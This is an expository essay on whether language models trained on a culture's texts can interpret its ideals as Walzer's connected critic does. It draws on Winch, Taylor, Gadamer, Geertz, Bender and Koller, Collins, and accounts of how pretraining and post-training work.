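# Whether training on a culture's texts gives a language model interpretive access to its ideals

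## Connected criticism and how a language model learns from text

Social criticism is the public judgment of a society's institutions and conduct by someone who wants them to change. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in the 1980s that the best social critics are connected critics, who argue with fellow members of their society from principles they share. A connected critic has to know the society's shared meanings, the understandings of values, roles and practices that members draw on when they argue. The critic also has to know the society's ideals, the standards it professes in its texts, rituals and public speech, whether or not it lives up to them.

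A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text. It learns from the writings of many societies without having belonged to any of them. This training might give it interpretive access to a tradition, which is the ability to interpret the tradition's ideals, including in new cases, in ways that members can recognize and argue with. Or the model might only repeat what members have already written. Which is true depends on what connected criticism requires and what a program can learn from text.

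### Where a critic's principles come from

The account of the connected critic comes from Walzer's *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, three lectures he gave at Harvard in November 1985 and published as a book in 1987. Walzer begins by asking how people arrive at a morality and describes three paths: discovery, invention and interpretation.

On the path of discovery, moral truth already exists and someone finds it. The religious model is Moses on the mountain. In the secular version, a philosopher sets aside personal interests and loyalties and looks at the world from what Thomas Nagel called "no particular point of view". Nagel's example of a principle discovered this way is that people should not be indifferent to the suffering of others. Walzer accepts the principle but says he already knew it. Discoveries that are new, by contrast, are hard to accept. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism,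 which bases morality on pleasure and pain alone, reaches conclusions so odd that, according to Walzer, most utilitarians adjust the calculation until the results roughly match what everyone thinks.

On the path of invention, there is no moral order to find, so people have to design one by a procedure that all could accept. In the best-known procedure, proposed by John Rawls, people choose principles as if they did not know their own talents, position or interests. Walzer doubts that principles chosen by people stripped of their way of life should bind them once they return to it, any more than a traveler has a duty to go on living in a hotel after returning home. He has more sympathy for a modest kind of invention, bordering on the third path, in which a philosopher works an existing morality into a clear model, as lawyers draw up a code from scattered laws.

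The interpreter starts from the morality that people have. Walzer compares this morality to a house that one family has lived in for generations, full of unplanned additions and objects with memories attached. He compares moral argument to the work of a judge who must find meaning in conflicting laws and precedents. He defends this path partly by describing how people argue. People who ask what the right thing to do is soon argue about narrower questions, such as which talents deserve reward and whether equal opportunity calls for quotas. Those questions arise only within a tradition in which people think of a life as a career. He also argues that discovery and invention never end argument. For example, Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. People immediately disputed how egalitarian the principle was, and they had to interpret it to get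 any further.

Walzer grants that nearly every society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty, and he calls these prohibitions a minimal code. The code provides a framework for a moral life, but nobody could deduce a whole way of living from it, and societies fill in the rest differently.

Walzer argues that critics who can only interpret an existing morality can still challenge the status quo, because existing moralities set standards that existing societies don't meet. He draws on Karl Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci to explain why. A ruling group has to justify itself to people who have ideas of their own, so it claims to serve everyone, and later critics can hold it to that claim. For the French revolutionaries, "equality" meant equality before the law and careers open to talent, but the word also had broader meanings, which radicals later used against the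 middle class that had made it a slogan.

Walzer writes that standards of this kind are found in legal and religious texts, moral tales, epic poems, codes of behavior and ritual practices. Ritual practices are harder to capture in text, but most of the list is writing or something people commonly write down, which is why the idea of a language model as an interpreter is worth taking seriously.

### Connected and detached critics

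On the conventional view, a critic must stand outside the society being criticized. Walzer says this requires both emotional and intellectual detachment. The critic, like an imperial judge in a colony, is free from the warmth and loyalty of membership, and so judges without passion or interest. The critic is also free from the society's own understandings, and so can judge it by standards from elsewhere.

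Walzer's connected critic is neither intellectually nor emotionally detached from the society being criticized. His examples include Gandhi in India and Orwell in Britain. Such critics may have traveled and picked up foreign ideas, but they tie those ideas to the local culture before using them, and they want the common enterprise to succeed. Walzer thinks they still need some distance from power and domination within the society, but this distance "is measured in inches".

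A critic can be intellectually detached from a society without being emotionally detached from it, or the reverse. As Gramsci describes them, Lenin and the Bolsheviks kept their emotional ties to Russia but brought home a doctrine with no Russian roots. Walzer considers them bad critics who could not persuade the Russian people and so had to compel them. His closest example of the reverse is Jean-Paul Sartre during the Algerian war. Sartre applied principles that his French readers already held, above all self-determination, but called himself a traitor to France. Walzer objects that people discount what a declared enemy tells them. Unlike anyone in Walzer's examples, a language model might have the intellectual connection to a society with neither loyalty nor enmity toward it.

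Walzer does allow that an outsider can become a social critic, provided the outsider "enters imaginatively into local practices and arrangements". He requires imagination and doesn't mention birth or residence. But the outsider has to enter into practices, and Walzer does not settle whether someone can do that by reading about them.

### Amos and Jonah

Walzer's third lecture illustrates the contrast with two figures from the Hebrew Bible. Amos prophesied in Israel in the eighth century BCE, when simple, uniform houses had given way to luxurious dwellings and hovels, as archaeological finds also suggest. He accuses the rich of lying down beside every altar "upon clothes taken in pledge". The line depends on a law in Exodus that anyone who takes a neighbor's garment as security for a loan must return it by sundown, because the neighbor has nothing else to sleep in. Amos does not explain the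 law because he can assume his listeners know it. The law is not universal. Modern societies have other rules for pawned goods, and Walzer sees no obvious injustice in them.

Amos also extends the tradition he inherits. The Exodus word for what the Egyptians did to the Israelites, *lahatz*, means to press down or crush, and sounds political. For the conduct of Israel's own merchants, Amos prefers *'ashok*, to exploit or defraud, which extends the old crime of oppression to a creditor who uses false weights. He then ranks the tradition's demands. The merchants observe the Sabbath but can hardly wait for it to end so that they can go back to cheating, and Amos concludes that the laws against oppression outrank the laws of worship. Walzer finds support for this ranking within the tradition, in Deuteronomy, where one purpose of the Sabbath is to let servants rest.

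Jonah goes to the foreign city of Nineveh and delivers a single sentence, that the city will be overthrown in forty days. He shows no knowledge of its gods, laws or history. The only offense named in the story is "violence". Walzer uses Amos's judgments on Israel's neighbors to work out what violence could mean between people with no shared history. Amos condemns the neighbors for cruelty in war, deporting a whole population, breaking a treaty and killing pregnant women. The minimal code forbids such acts but does not address the domestic life of those nations.

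Comparing Amos on Israel with Amos on foreign nations is more telling than comparing him with Jonah, because the critic and his gifts stay the same while his knowledge of the people and his tie to them differ. Amos is nearly as brief and general about Damascus or Gaza as Jonah is about Nineveh. Walzer writes that in a strange country Amos would be "tongueless", because he might see the oppression but could not name it or speak to anyone's heart about it.

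Walzer notes the irony that the people of Nineveh repented, while none of Israel's own prophets had similar success, but he sets it aside. If critics were judged by results, Jonah would be the better one. Walzer instead judges criticism by how far it reaches into a society's life, and the example supports him only on that point.

Walzer attributes the difference to Amos's membership, by which he could mean that Amos knows his listeners' values, that they recognize him as one of their own, or that he cares what becomes of them. All three occur together in a prophet, so Walzer had little reason to separate them.

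Walzer's later essay *Social Criticism and Social Theory* describes connection in terms of three virtues. The critic needs the courage to criticize people who are close, compassion for the society's victims, and a "good eye", a readiness to see what is happening even when a theory directs attention elsewhere. Walzer's example of a bad eye is the American intellectuals who were so gripped by the theory of totalitarianism that they overlooked burning villages in Vietnam. Amos saw well enough without a social theory in the modern sense. None of these virtues consists in having read the right texts. Yet the same essay credits John Stuart Mill's book on the subjection of women to knowledge he probably got from Harriet Taylor, who described to him a distress and anger that he had not felt himself. A critic can evidently learn some of what is needed from another person's words.

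### Pretraining

Walzer was writing about people, decades before language models existed, and other writers later applied his ideas to the models. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) used a distinction from a 1994 book by Walzer between the "thick" morality of a particular culture, with its contingent detail, and a "thin" morality that might hold for everyone. They argued against searching for a core morality to build into machines, since one that pleased everybody would have to be thin, and favored many AI systems that communities could adapt to their own standards. Their argument concerns which morality a system should follow. Whether a system can read a thick morality well enough to criticize a society from inside it is a separate question, which depends on how training works.

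The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers assemble a corpus, the body of text on which the model will train, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really follows and computes a loss:

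L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all positions. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers L. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses the same log loss and multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of a whole sequence. Lowering L therefore makes the whole corpus more probable under the model.

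Averaged over a corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows, and nothing in the formula refers to truth, justice or quality of argument. Suppose nine in ten ancient writers who discussed sacrifice called it the heart of religion. A model that gave this reading a 90% probability would have a much lower loss than one that always predicted Amos's reading, however good his reading was. But the probabilities depend on context, so after a page in the voice of Amos, the likely next sentence is one that Amos might have spoken.

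Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text accurately requires a model to learn about whatever produced it. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, for example, a model needs to know how to multiply. They also gave a pretrained model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. The model wrote that David chose his own ambitions and supplied a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues hold that such a continuation requires modeling what both characters believe and want. By the same reasoning, a model that had to predict complaints about pledged garments kept overnight would do better if it had some grasp of the law of the pledge. Prediction could teach values in this way, but how much it does remains open,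 because a model could predict famous texts just as well by memorizing their phrases.

### Post-training

A pretrained model continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions in a set manner and with set values. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of training one family of models, so the stages can be compared. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third stage trained the models on long documents. For the larger of two models, with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days on a large computing cluster, and post-training took about nine. Midtraining overlaps in content with post-training, because its data already included instructions and examples of step-by-step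 reasoning.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same log loss to pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference optimization comes next: developers collect pairs of responses in which people or programs have marked one as better, and train the model to favor the better kind. In one common form the model learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_ref)

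where r is an estimated reward for response y to prompt x, p_ref is the model before this step, and KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 1, a response whose reward is 2 points higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 7.4. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats a simplified version of this step as a reweighting of what the pretrained model already offers. On that picture a reading that pretraining left at almost no probability will usually stay rare, and one that it left at zero cannot appear. Olmo 3 also went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, for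 instance because a program can verify them.

Even so, a small amount of later training can change what a model says about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two public datasets and tracked their answers to 550 value-laden questions in 11 topic areas. Another model classified each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the probability of support by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer. Further training on standard preference data changed the models' answers little, because the preferred and rejected responses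 expressed almost the same values. The answers did shift when Bhatia and colleagues used preference data they had built with a clear contrast in values.

The study used small models, measured values coarsely with only three stances, and did not measure how much pretraining contributes to a model's values. But both versions of the Llama model started from the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from fine-tuning. A model's default answer to a question of value, given when nothing in the prompt points to a particular culture, is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned about any tradition.

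Marks and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. Such a model could speak as Amos on request and still answer everyday questions as a very different character. They are unsure how complete this account, the *persona selection model*, is. Anthropic's summary of it leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals apart from the character's, and whether models with longer post-training will be less like characters.

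### Four questions

Amos did several things at once, and a model might manage only some of them, so the question of interpretive access has four parts.

One test of interpretive access is whether a model can apply a tradition's value concepts to new cases, as Amos did when he took the idea of oppression from Pharaoh's Egypt and applied it to the grain market. Completing his verses correctly is weak evidence of this ability, because the training corpus probably contains many copies of the Bible. A sound judgment on a case that no member of the tradition has discussed would be better evidence.

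*Can a language model find a better reading than the usual one?* The prophet Amos put justice above ritual, opposing the priest Amaziah, who had the authority of the shrine and the support of the king. Walzer holds that the best interpretation is not the sum of all the others, but pretraining rewards a model for matching what people commonly write.

Amos addressed Israel as an Israelite. A model's corpus mixes the writings of many societies, and post-training adds a manner and values that its developers chose. Its parameters could encode Amos's knowledge of Israel, and its output could still sound like Jonah, an outsider in Nineveh, unless someone asks for criticism that draws on that knowledge.

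Amos belonged to the people whose ruin he foretold, and he took a risk in telling them. A language model has no such tie to a culture, which may not matter if knowing the culture's shared meanings is enough to criticize it from within. But if concern for the outcome guides what a critic notices or makes people listen, a model could interpret a tradition correctly and still fall short of what Walzer described. Members of the culture can still judge the model's interpretations. For Walzer, recognizing themselves in an interpretation is a necessary but not sufficient sign that it succeeds.

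## Whether a way of life can be understood from its texts

Walzer allowed that an outsider can become a social critic by entering imaginatively into local practices, but he left open whether reading about them is enough. Philosophers and anthropologists had long disagreed about whether scholars of foreign or ancient societies must take part in a way of life to understand it, or can understand it through careful interpretation. A language model is a harder case than any scholar, because a scholar has taken part in at least one way of life and a model has only text.

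### Understanding as taking part

The British philosopher Peter Winch gave the classic argument that understanding a way of life requires participation in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that meaningful action follows rules. Someone who puts a slip of paper between the pages of a book is using a bookmark only if they intend to use it to find their place later. An observer could record every movement of the paper and still not understand what the person was doing.

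Winch then asked what following a rule involves. Suppose a teacher writes 1, 3, 5, 7 and asks a pupil to continue. Endlessly many formulas fit those four numbers, so the numbers alone do not settle what "going on in the same way" would be. A person follows a rule only if there is a difference between getting it right and getting it wrong, and for Winch that difference depends on other people who could recognize a mistake. The law of the pledge, on which Amos relied, works the same way. Whether it covers a blanket as well as a garment, or the tools a laborer needs at dawn, depends on what people who live by it would count as the same kind of case. (John McDowell later made a related argument about value words, which an outsider who lacks a community's concerns might be unable to extend.)

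A remark in Winch's book now reads like an objection to language models. He wrote that a person who understands Chinese is not someone with a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities of Chinese words, and that someone could have all those statistics without knowing that they concerned a language. But a model trained to predict the next word can hold a conversation in Chinese, which Winch's imagined statistician presumably could not. The example still distinguishes understanding a language from knowing its statistics, but it is no longer evidence that a system built from statistics must fail where a speaker would succeed.

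Winch returned to the subject in his 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society*. According to Lagerspetz and Ahlskog in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, he argued that scholars have to understand ideas of witchcraft from the inside, starting with how the people involved understand themselves. On this view, belief in witchcraft is one of many human ways of coping with a world full of conflict and accident, not a failed attempt at science. Winch's main example was the Azande of central Africa. He did no fieldwork among them but relied on a book by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who had lived with them, and he used Evans-Pritchard's own evidence to dispute some of the book's conclusions. So the participation Winch demanded must be something a reader can achieve in imagination. His example supports learning from texts, though somebody else had to take part first and write about it.

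In his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the philosopher Charles Taylor asked how anyone could know that an interpretation is correct. An interpreter takes something unclear, such as a text or a piece of conduct, and tries to bring out its sense. If another person doesn't see that the interpretation fits, the interpreter can only point to other passages and say how those should be read. The other person may reject those readings too. The grounds for a reading are always more readings, which philosophers call the hermeneutical circle. Unless the two people share an understanding of the language in question, argument can take them no further.

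Taylor also held that the meaning of a situation or an action is always *for* someone and *of* something, and that it exists only in a *field*, in contrast with other meanings. His example is the way a subordinate behaves toward a superior. People can see it as respectful, cringing, ironical or insolent, and each of these descriptions gets its sense partly from the others, much as "red" does from "blue" and "green". A program that learns from text is well placed to pick up contrasts among words, but the contrasts in Taylor's example depend on practices as well as vocabulary, because these ways of behaving are available only in a society with relations of rank and command.

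In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Charles Taylor calls humans self-interpreting animals, whose lives have no structure of meaning apart from their own interpretations of it. He then applies the idea to whole practices. People can negotiate only if they count as separate parties, each free to walk away. In a village that decides everything by consensus, nobody can negotiate in that sense, whatever words they use. The idea of separate parties is part of what negotiating is, so an opinion survey that treated it as a belief held by individuals would miss it.

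People usually take this argument to favor participation, but it also gives some support to learning from texts. If people's interpretations help make up their practices, some of what they write is part of those practices. A contract, a court's judgment or a written prayer is an act within a way of life, not a description of it from outside. A corpus contains many such acts, but much less of the practices that people carry on through gesture, tone and example.

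The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's main subject in *Truth and Method* (1960) was how people read works from the distant past, so he could not have required an interpreter to share the author's life. He held that readers always start from expectations their own tradition has given them. He called the range of what a person can see from such a standpoint a horizon. In his view, a reader understands a text when it challenges those expectations and the reader's horizon widens to include its meaning. He called this a fusion of horizons. He also thought that understanding a text includes applying it, as when a judge understands a statute by working out what it requires in the case at hand. This is close to Walzer's picture of the moral interpreter.

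On Gadamer's view, an interpreter needs a standpoint, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, suggests that a model has a "distorted analogue" of a horizon, formed by the statistical regularities of its corpus instead of lived experience. He worries that researchers who use models to analyze political speech may get a fluent reading of an Arabic text that rests on assumptions common in English. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Gadamer's horizons belong to people whom a text can surprise and change. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it processes a new text, although the text does affect what it produces next. Perhaps this effect is enough for a reading to improve during a conversation, but it is a weaker kind of change than Gadamer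 had in mind.

### The ethnographer and the wink

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who did long fieldwork in Indonesia and Morocco, denied that an ethnographer has to become a native to grasp what he called "the native's point of view". His 1974 essay on the subject began with the scandal over Bronisław Malinowski's private diary, published in 1967. Malinowski had made his name by living among the Trobriand Islanders near New Guinea and describing their lives with great insight, but the diary showed that he had often disliked them. His success as an ethnographer suggests that the work does not depend on fellow feeling.

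Geertz concluded that the ethnographer's task is to work out the concepts through which people interpret their own experience. People express these concepts publicly in words, images, institutions and conduct. In Bali, for instance, Geertz studied how people name one another, including by birth order and, for parents, by their children's names. He concluded that the Balinese present a person more as the holder of a standard position than as a unique individual. He compared this kind of understanding to getting a joke or catching an allusion. Malinowski's case also shows that knowledge of a people and affection for them, which Amos had together, can occur separately.

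Such an ethnographer produces what is called thick description. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) recounts that Geertz took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who illustrated it with the movement of an eyelid. A thin description records a rapid contraction of a muscle. The same contraction could be an involuntary twitch, a wink, or a parody of somebody else's wink, and a description that distinguishes them has to mention intentions and social conventions. Geertz's own best-known example is the Balinese cockfight, where two owners may bet large, equal sums even when one bird is visibly weaker. This is a foolish way to make money, but the bets are about loyalty and saving face.

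In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that because thick descriptions are made of words, language models could help produce and process them on a scale that no staff of anthropologists could match. One of their examples is Malinowski's study of the Kula ring, in which islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the transactions by price could not have explained why. Kommers and colleagues hope to give hospitals, schools and online platforms richer information than numbers. They list combining lived experience with critical distance among the problems still to solve. They set aside whether a model itself understands anything, and their proposal could succeed even if people supplied every interpretation.

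Schmer-Galunder is more doubtful, because an anthropologist gets a thick description by joining in daily life for one to three years. Her main target is inferring people's values from their behavior and stated preferences, which is thin in Ryle's sense. A text corpus is richer than that, since it includes novels, letters, trial records and Geertz's own books. But her point about fieldwork still matters, because Geertz, without becoming Balinese, could ask a man why he had placed a bet and watch how the neighbors took the answer. A model, like a reader of Geertz, has access only to the winks that someone noticed and wrote down. People seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so the understandings that members share most completely may leave the fewest traces in their texts.

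### Form and meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic doubt in 2020, that text alone might teach a machine no meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can reply with the kind of praise that has followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give her useful advice.

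Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only from two people's messages cannot help when one of them is attacked by a bear. Current models, whose corpora describe bears and sticks at length, do give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can still say that the advice means nothing to the machine. That may be right, but it is less relevant to interpretive access, which depends on the readings a model gives.

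One reply to the octopus argument is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill defended a view of this kind in 2022. The view is more plausible for words that name ideals than for words like "stick". Nobody can point at justice, and people learn the word largely through its connections with desert, equality, theft and punishment. Taylor's account of meaning in a field gives this reply some support, although he would add that the connections include practices as well as words.

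Another reply is that a model inherits meaning from the people whose words it learned. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words might refer in the same way. This may answer Bender and Koller, but it does little to show that a model has interpretive access to a culture's ideals. Just as Putnam could talk about elms without being able to identify one, a model could inherit Amos's word for exploitation and write sentences about exploitation without being able to recognize a new case.

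Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) give the boldest version of the relational view in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. They define a concept by its links, so the concept of fairness is everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness. A child builds up these links by hearing, for example, that effort fairly earns reward. They treat a whole society as if it were an agent with concepts, which they call the *social totality*. The social totality's concept of fairness contains every use that people have made of the word, including the conflicts between those uses. They argue that all text taken together is a very good model of this totality, and that a language model, because it approximates all text, has morality "in concept" before any post-training. They count the model's lack of a physical body as an advantage, since a body ties its owner to one point of view and social meanings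 are what people have in common.

Pock and colleagues offer a theory without experiments, and they concede that cultures with strong oral traditions get lost in such a model. They also concede that a model does not give one context priority over another, so it can hold many contradictory meanings of a word at once. They regard this as a strength, because societies contradict themselves too, but it is a difficulty for a social critic. Amos had to decide which of Israel's commitments came first, but a model that contains every use of "justice" includes Amaziah's as well as his and ranks neither above the other. A prompt can restrict the model to one tradition or voice, though the person who writes it has then already done some of the interpreting.

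Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They say that large claims for language models rest on the mistaken assumptions that a language is a complete thing a program could model and that data could capture all of it. They draw on enactive cognitive science, which studies the mind as the activity of a living body in its surroundings. On this view, language is something people do together, and a record of what they said leaves out the activity itself. Language also has three features that models lack. It is embodied, and it is participatory, in that speakers constantly repair each other's meaning. According to research they cite, someone asks for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. The third feature is that language is precarious, because speakers have something to lose.

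Birhane and McGann's main example is *algospeak*, words people invent to get past automatic filters on social media. Users write "unalive" for dead, "accountants" for sex workers and "leg booty" for LGBT+. They coin these words because the subjects matter to them, and others understand because they share the situation. Birhane and McGann accept that a model can adopt a new word from a prompt, but doubt that it would invent one under this kind of pressure.

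If they are right, a language model is not a participant in human conversation, but it may still be able to interpret what participants wrote. No historian can ask an ancient Israelite for clarification or share the risks of speaking at the shrine where Amos confronted Amaziah. Walzer interpreted Amos from a text some 2,700 years later, and his lecture would have been impossible if live participation were necessary. But he could also draw on other practices, including those of a Jewish tradition that still reads the prophets, so his case does not show that text alone is enough. Algospeak supports the narrower point that written explanations lag behind use, since the people who first wrote "unalive" understood it before any corpus contained an explanation.

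### Fluency without practice

The British sociologist Harry Collins has spent his career asking how much a person can learn about a practice just from talk. In the mid-1990s he began a long study of the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was having technical arguments with them, although he was not a physicist. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, which a person can acquire without being able to do the work.

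Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to the claim that a group can develop a language for its practice only by engaging in the practice, but an individual can learn that language from the group and come to understand the practice through talk alone. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, people would not understand it, because its way of life would be too different. Collins replied that a lion cub capable of conversation, raised among people, would learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting in one. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that someone with only interactional expertise could be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture and did not really believe it at first. They tested it with people who had been blind from a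 very early age, expecting to find a point where it failed, and were surprised not to find one.

The tests use a version of the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed for machines. A judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after spending nearly a decade among physicists in the field. The organizers made this easier by banning mathematical questions and leaving out personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also edited the dialogues to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Collins's success is good evidence that a person can learn a field's technical judgment from conversation, but the test didn't measure whether he could do the calculations.

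An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, shows how demanding this kind of fluency is. LIGO was a project to build detectors four kilometers long, and Collins pressed Barish on whether the team had learned enough from its 40-meter prototype. Barish replied that the prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins stopped his transcript there and challenged readers to work out his own reply. If they could, he wrote, perhaps his long stay with the physicists had not been necessary. He had asked whether the prototype had run with power recycling, a method of building up the light in the detector. It had not, and Barish conceded that power recycling could introduce new noise.

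The prediction task Collins set his readers is very close to the one developers train language models on. A model may well have seen this transcript, so the transcript would no longer be a fair test. But a model that could regularly supply the next good move in unpublished arguments among physicists would have interactional expertise by a measure Collins himself proposed.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) nevertheless denies that models have such understanding. He acknowledges that his research partly supports the new AI, since it treats language as the foundation of most expertise, but he objects that models learn the wrong language in the wrong order. By language he mainly means speech among members of a group, which conveys tacit knowledge that nobody has spelled out. He compares society to a cauliflower, in which each floret contains smaller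 florets. Children begin in the family, where they learn to talk and to tell truth from lies, and then join smaller and more specialized groups through school and work. A model takes in the writings of all these groups without ever having had a family, and people correct it afterward. As an illustration, Collins reports that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles.

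Invented books show that an early chatbot was unreliable about facts, which is a different failing from not understanding a society. Collins also does not test whether the order of learning affects the result. He allows that models that could handle speech and recognize objects well enough might acquire something equivalent to an upbringing. His denial therefore rests on what models have had the chance to learn, and new training could overturn it. Even then, a model's knowledge of a living tradition would go out of date after its corpus ended. Collins and Evans describe a similar limit in people when they call interactional expertise parasitic on practitioners, because a person's command of the language would wither or become distorted without regular contact with them. Nobody can supply that contact for ancient Israel, since its practitioners are dead.

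### What physicists tell one another

In later work with the computer scientist Simon Thorne, Collins tried to show what is missing from the written record. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne 2026) starts from an earlier survey in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent said he clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. But the physicists recognized the paper as fringe science and chose not to follow it up.

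Collins and Thorne list eight reasons. Collins supplied one himself, that scientific training directs attention to some things and away from others. The physicists gave the other seven:

- Unspoken features of the paper's style put them off.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had not come across this article or anything similar by him.
- He had little record of scientific achievement.
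- The journal and the paper were "incestuous" in their authors and citations.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, a line of argument past its "sell-by date".

According to Collins and Thorne, these judgments are almost entirely tacit, and physicists learn to make them by talking with one another in small, closed groups. Language models have no access to that talk. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources. The physicists' seven reasons suggest that it often could, because five of them concern the standing of the author, the article or the journal, which leaves traces in citations and lists of publications. But Collins and Thorne add that a purely statistical standard would exclude every radical new idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider one, more readily if the person proposing it has earned respect. They did so for Joe Weber,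 who claimed that his own type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had thought. This is a reasonable account of how physicists judge, but it doesn't show how models judge, because Collins and Thorne did not report giving the fringe paper to any model.

Their best example of knowledge that people had before anyone wrote it down is how to build a type of gas laser. Many scientists who worked from circuit diagrams set a heavy component, the capacitor, on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode, and their lasers could work. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to matter. People could follow the practice without knowing this, and the explanation was published only later.

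Traditions of value could easily contain this kind of knowledge. Members of a society hear many appeals to its ideals, and they treat some as serious and others as cranky, often without being able to say why. A model that learned only from the written appeals might weight them all equally or by how often people repeated them. But the laser example also shows that such knowledge can end up in writing. Members of a long literate tradition have had centuries to argue about its unspoken assumptions, and much religious and legal commentary consists of these arguments.

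### A puzzle that nobody had written about

Collins and Thorne also argue that when language models seem to get cleverer, the intelligence belongs to people. On their account, people discuss a new problem, the discussion enters the corpus, and later models repeat the solution. Developers may also insert corrections by hand.

Collins and Thorne take their evidence from the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to door B, because the car is behind it with probability 2/3. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, as if the contestant could not see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins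 and Thorne presume that the models had absorbed the online discussion or that someone had corrected them.

In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem. After the apocalypse, a few survivors play the game with a car in one box and goats in the other two. The contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch. All 20 models on their panel advised switching to box B. Several answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none included the possibility that survivors might prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne also put the question to people and kept ten of the 14 replies. All ten raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which holds one with probability 2/3.

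The contrast is striking, but the people and the models did not face quite the same task. The researchers first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, who could then guess that the setting had been changed for a reason. Collins and Thorne discarded four replies, including an unexplained "yes", which was the models' answer, and an unexplained "no". Several of the ten people also struggled with the probabilities. The researchers did not report asking the models which prize a survivor would want. If asked, a model might well have said that goats give milk and that fuel would run out. In that case, it had the relevant understanding but failed to use it because the question looked so much like a familiar one.

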